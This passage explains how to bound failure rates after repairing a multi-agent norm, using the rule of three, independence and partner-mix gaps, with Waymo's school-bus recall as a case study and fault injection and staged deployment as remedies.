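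After a repair, the engineer first repeats the failed run and the tests that the old norm passed, then uses new runs to estimate how often the repaired norm still fails. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*nq*) when *q* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *nq* is about 3, so if *n* runs produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

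A hundred clean runs therefore give a bound of 3%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Changing the norm again restarts the count, because runs with the old version provide no direct evidence about the new one.

The random tie-break shows how weak a small test is. At *p* = 0.5, about one meeting in a thousand lasts more than ten rounds, so a test of 100 meetings would contain no such case about 91% of the time. The 3% bound would be correct, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from the clean result that long standoffs never happen.

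Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rides would mean more than 40 failures a week.

The formula also requires independent runs. Repeating a run 30,000 times from the same seed gives no more evidence than running it once. In the passage, 30,000 runs of two deterministic robots without memory would only repeat each of the 90 joint states hundreds of times.

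The simulations by Cai and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence. Under their assumptions, the safety proof covers every run, so clean simulations mainly check that the program matches the proof. No proof covers deadlock at the higher traffic levels they simulated. At those levels, 100 clean runs on each map put an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of deadlock in a run, and that bound covers only deadlocks that would appear within 250 steps.

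### When the test leaves something out

The bound applies only to the mix of situations and partners in the test. Suppose an engineer runs keep-right robots against each other 30,000 times without a failure, but in the real building 2% of head-on meetings are with keep-left robots. All of those meetings end in deadlock, so the overall failure rate is at least 2%, or 200 times the bound. More runs with the same partners would not reveal these deadlocks.

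Simulated partners can be unrealistic in less obvious ways. They may always signal before turning, brake at the same rate, or give way sooner than real drivers. The repaired norm may then work only because the simulated partners behave this way.

A test result can also become out of date without any change to the agent that passed. Suppose A waits when blocked, and its maker tests it against B, which sidesteps. They always get past each other. If B's maker then changes B to wait too, the two will deadlock the next time they meet head-on in one lane. A's maker may not know that B has changed.

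Another gap is shared events, which make many agents fail together. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Even thousands of simulations of separate meetings would not include such an event, and a low failure rate for individual cars does not limit how many can fail at once.

### The school-bus repairs

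Waymo's attempts to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses show how hard it is to judge a repair. Re-testing poses the same problem here as it does for standoffs, although the rule concerns only one car and one bus. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025. According to The Star, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five incidents in November after Waymo had issued a software update to fix the problem.

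In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The official who provided the buses told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. Even if the cars had responded correctly to a bus 100 times in the test, the upper bound on their failure rate would still have been 3%. A parking lot also lacks much of what happens on a street.

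Waymo then announced a voluntary recall and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered a software update to 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The board is also investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, after the recall.

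The failure involved a stopped bus, human drivers who passed it, a car that asked for help, and a remote worker who gave the wrong answer. A test with only buses and Waymo cars would not have produced this sequence, and updating the car's recognition of buses might not have prevented it.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how outsiders can be confident the next time a company says it has solved a problem. He also gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations may be ten times that of human drivers. The repeated incidents are stronger evidence than that comparison, but the updates may still have reduced the rate without bringing it to zero.

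### Making the test more like the street

Engineers can reduce these gaps by varying the partners, deliberately causing faults, and deploying in stages.

Pruekprasert and colleagues test their law-abiding car against cars that claim priority but give way when necessary, cars that never give up priority, and cars that accelerate at random. This is much harder than a test against copies of the same polite driver. It still can't include every possible driver, so the engineer has to decide which ones are likely enough to matter.

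Fault injection, or deliberately causing faults, tests whether a repair still works when its assumptions fail. Casimiro and colleagues simulated their system of asking for permission to cross with lost messages, noisy sensors and malicious drivers, and their preliminary results showed fewer dangerous situations and collisions. But they tested only left turns across a priority lane, without real vehicles. Fault injection also covers only the faults somebody thought to include. An engineer who simulates lost messages but always has the remote worker answer correctly would miss the school-bus failure described above.

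In a staged deployment, a company starts with a few agents in a limited area and expands only if they do well. This exposes the agents to real partners and to events nobody thought to simulate, but any failures now affect real people. The company must also be willing to go back a stage. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to get past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

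But a small deployment can't reveal a failure that requires a large one. In the earlier calculation with 20 remote workers, no queue forms until more than 120 cars are in the blackout, so a trial with 60 would not have produced one. After the power cut, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation checks to match its current scale. A company can partly make up for this by simulating the next stage before it expands, with the full number of cars, the actual number of remote workers and one event that affects every car.

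Companies could also publish the starting situations, partners' software versions, injected faults and number of runs in their re-tests. Outsiders could then work out what a clean result rules out and see when another maker's update has made a new test necessary.
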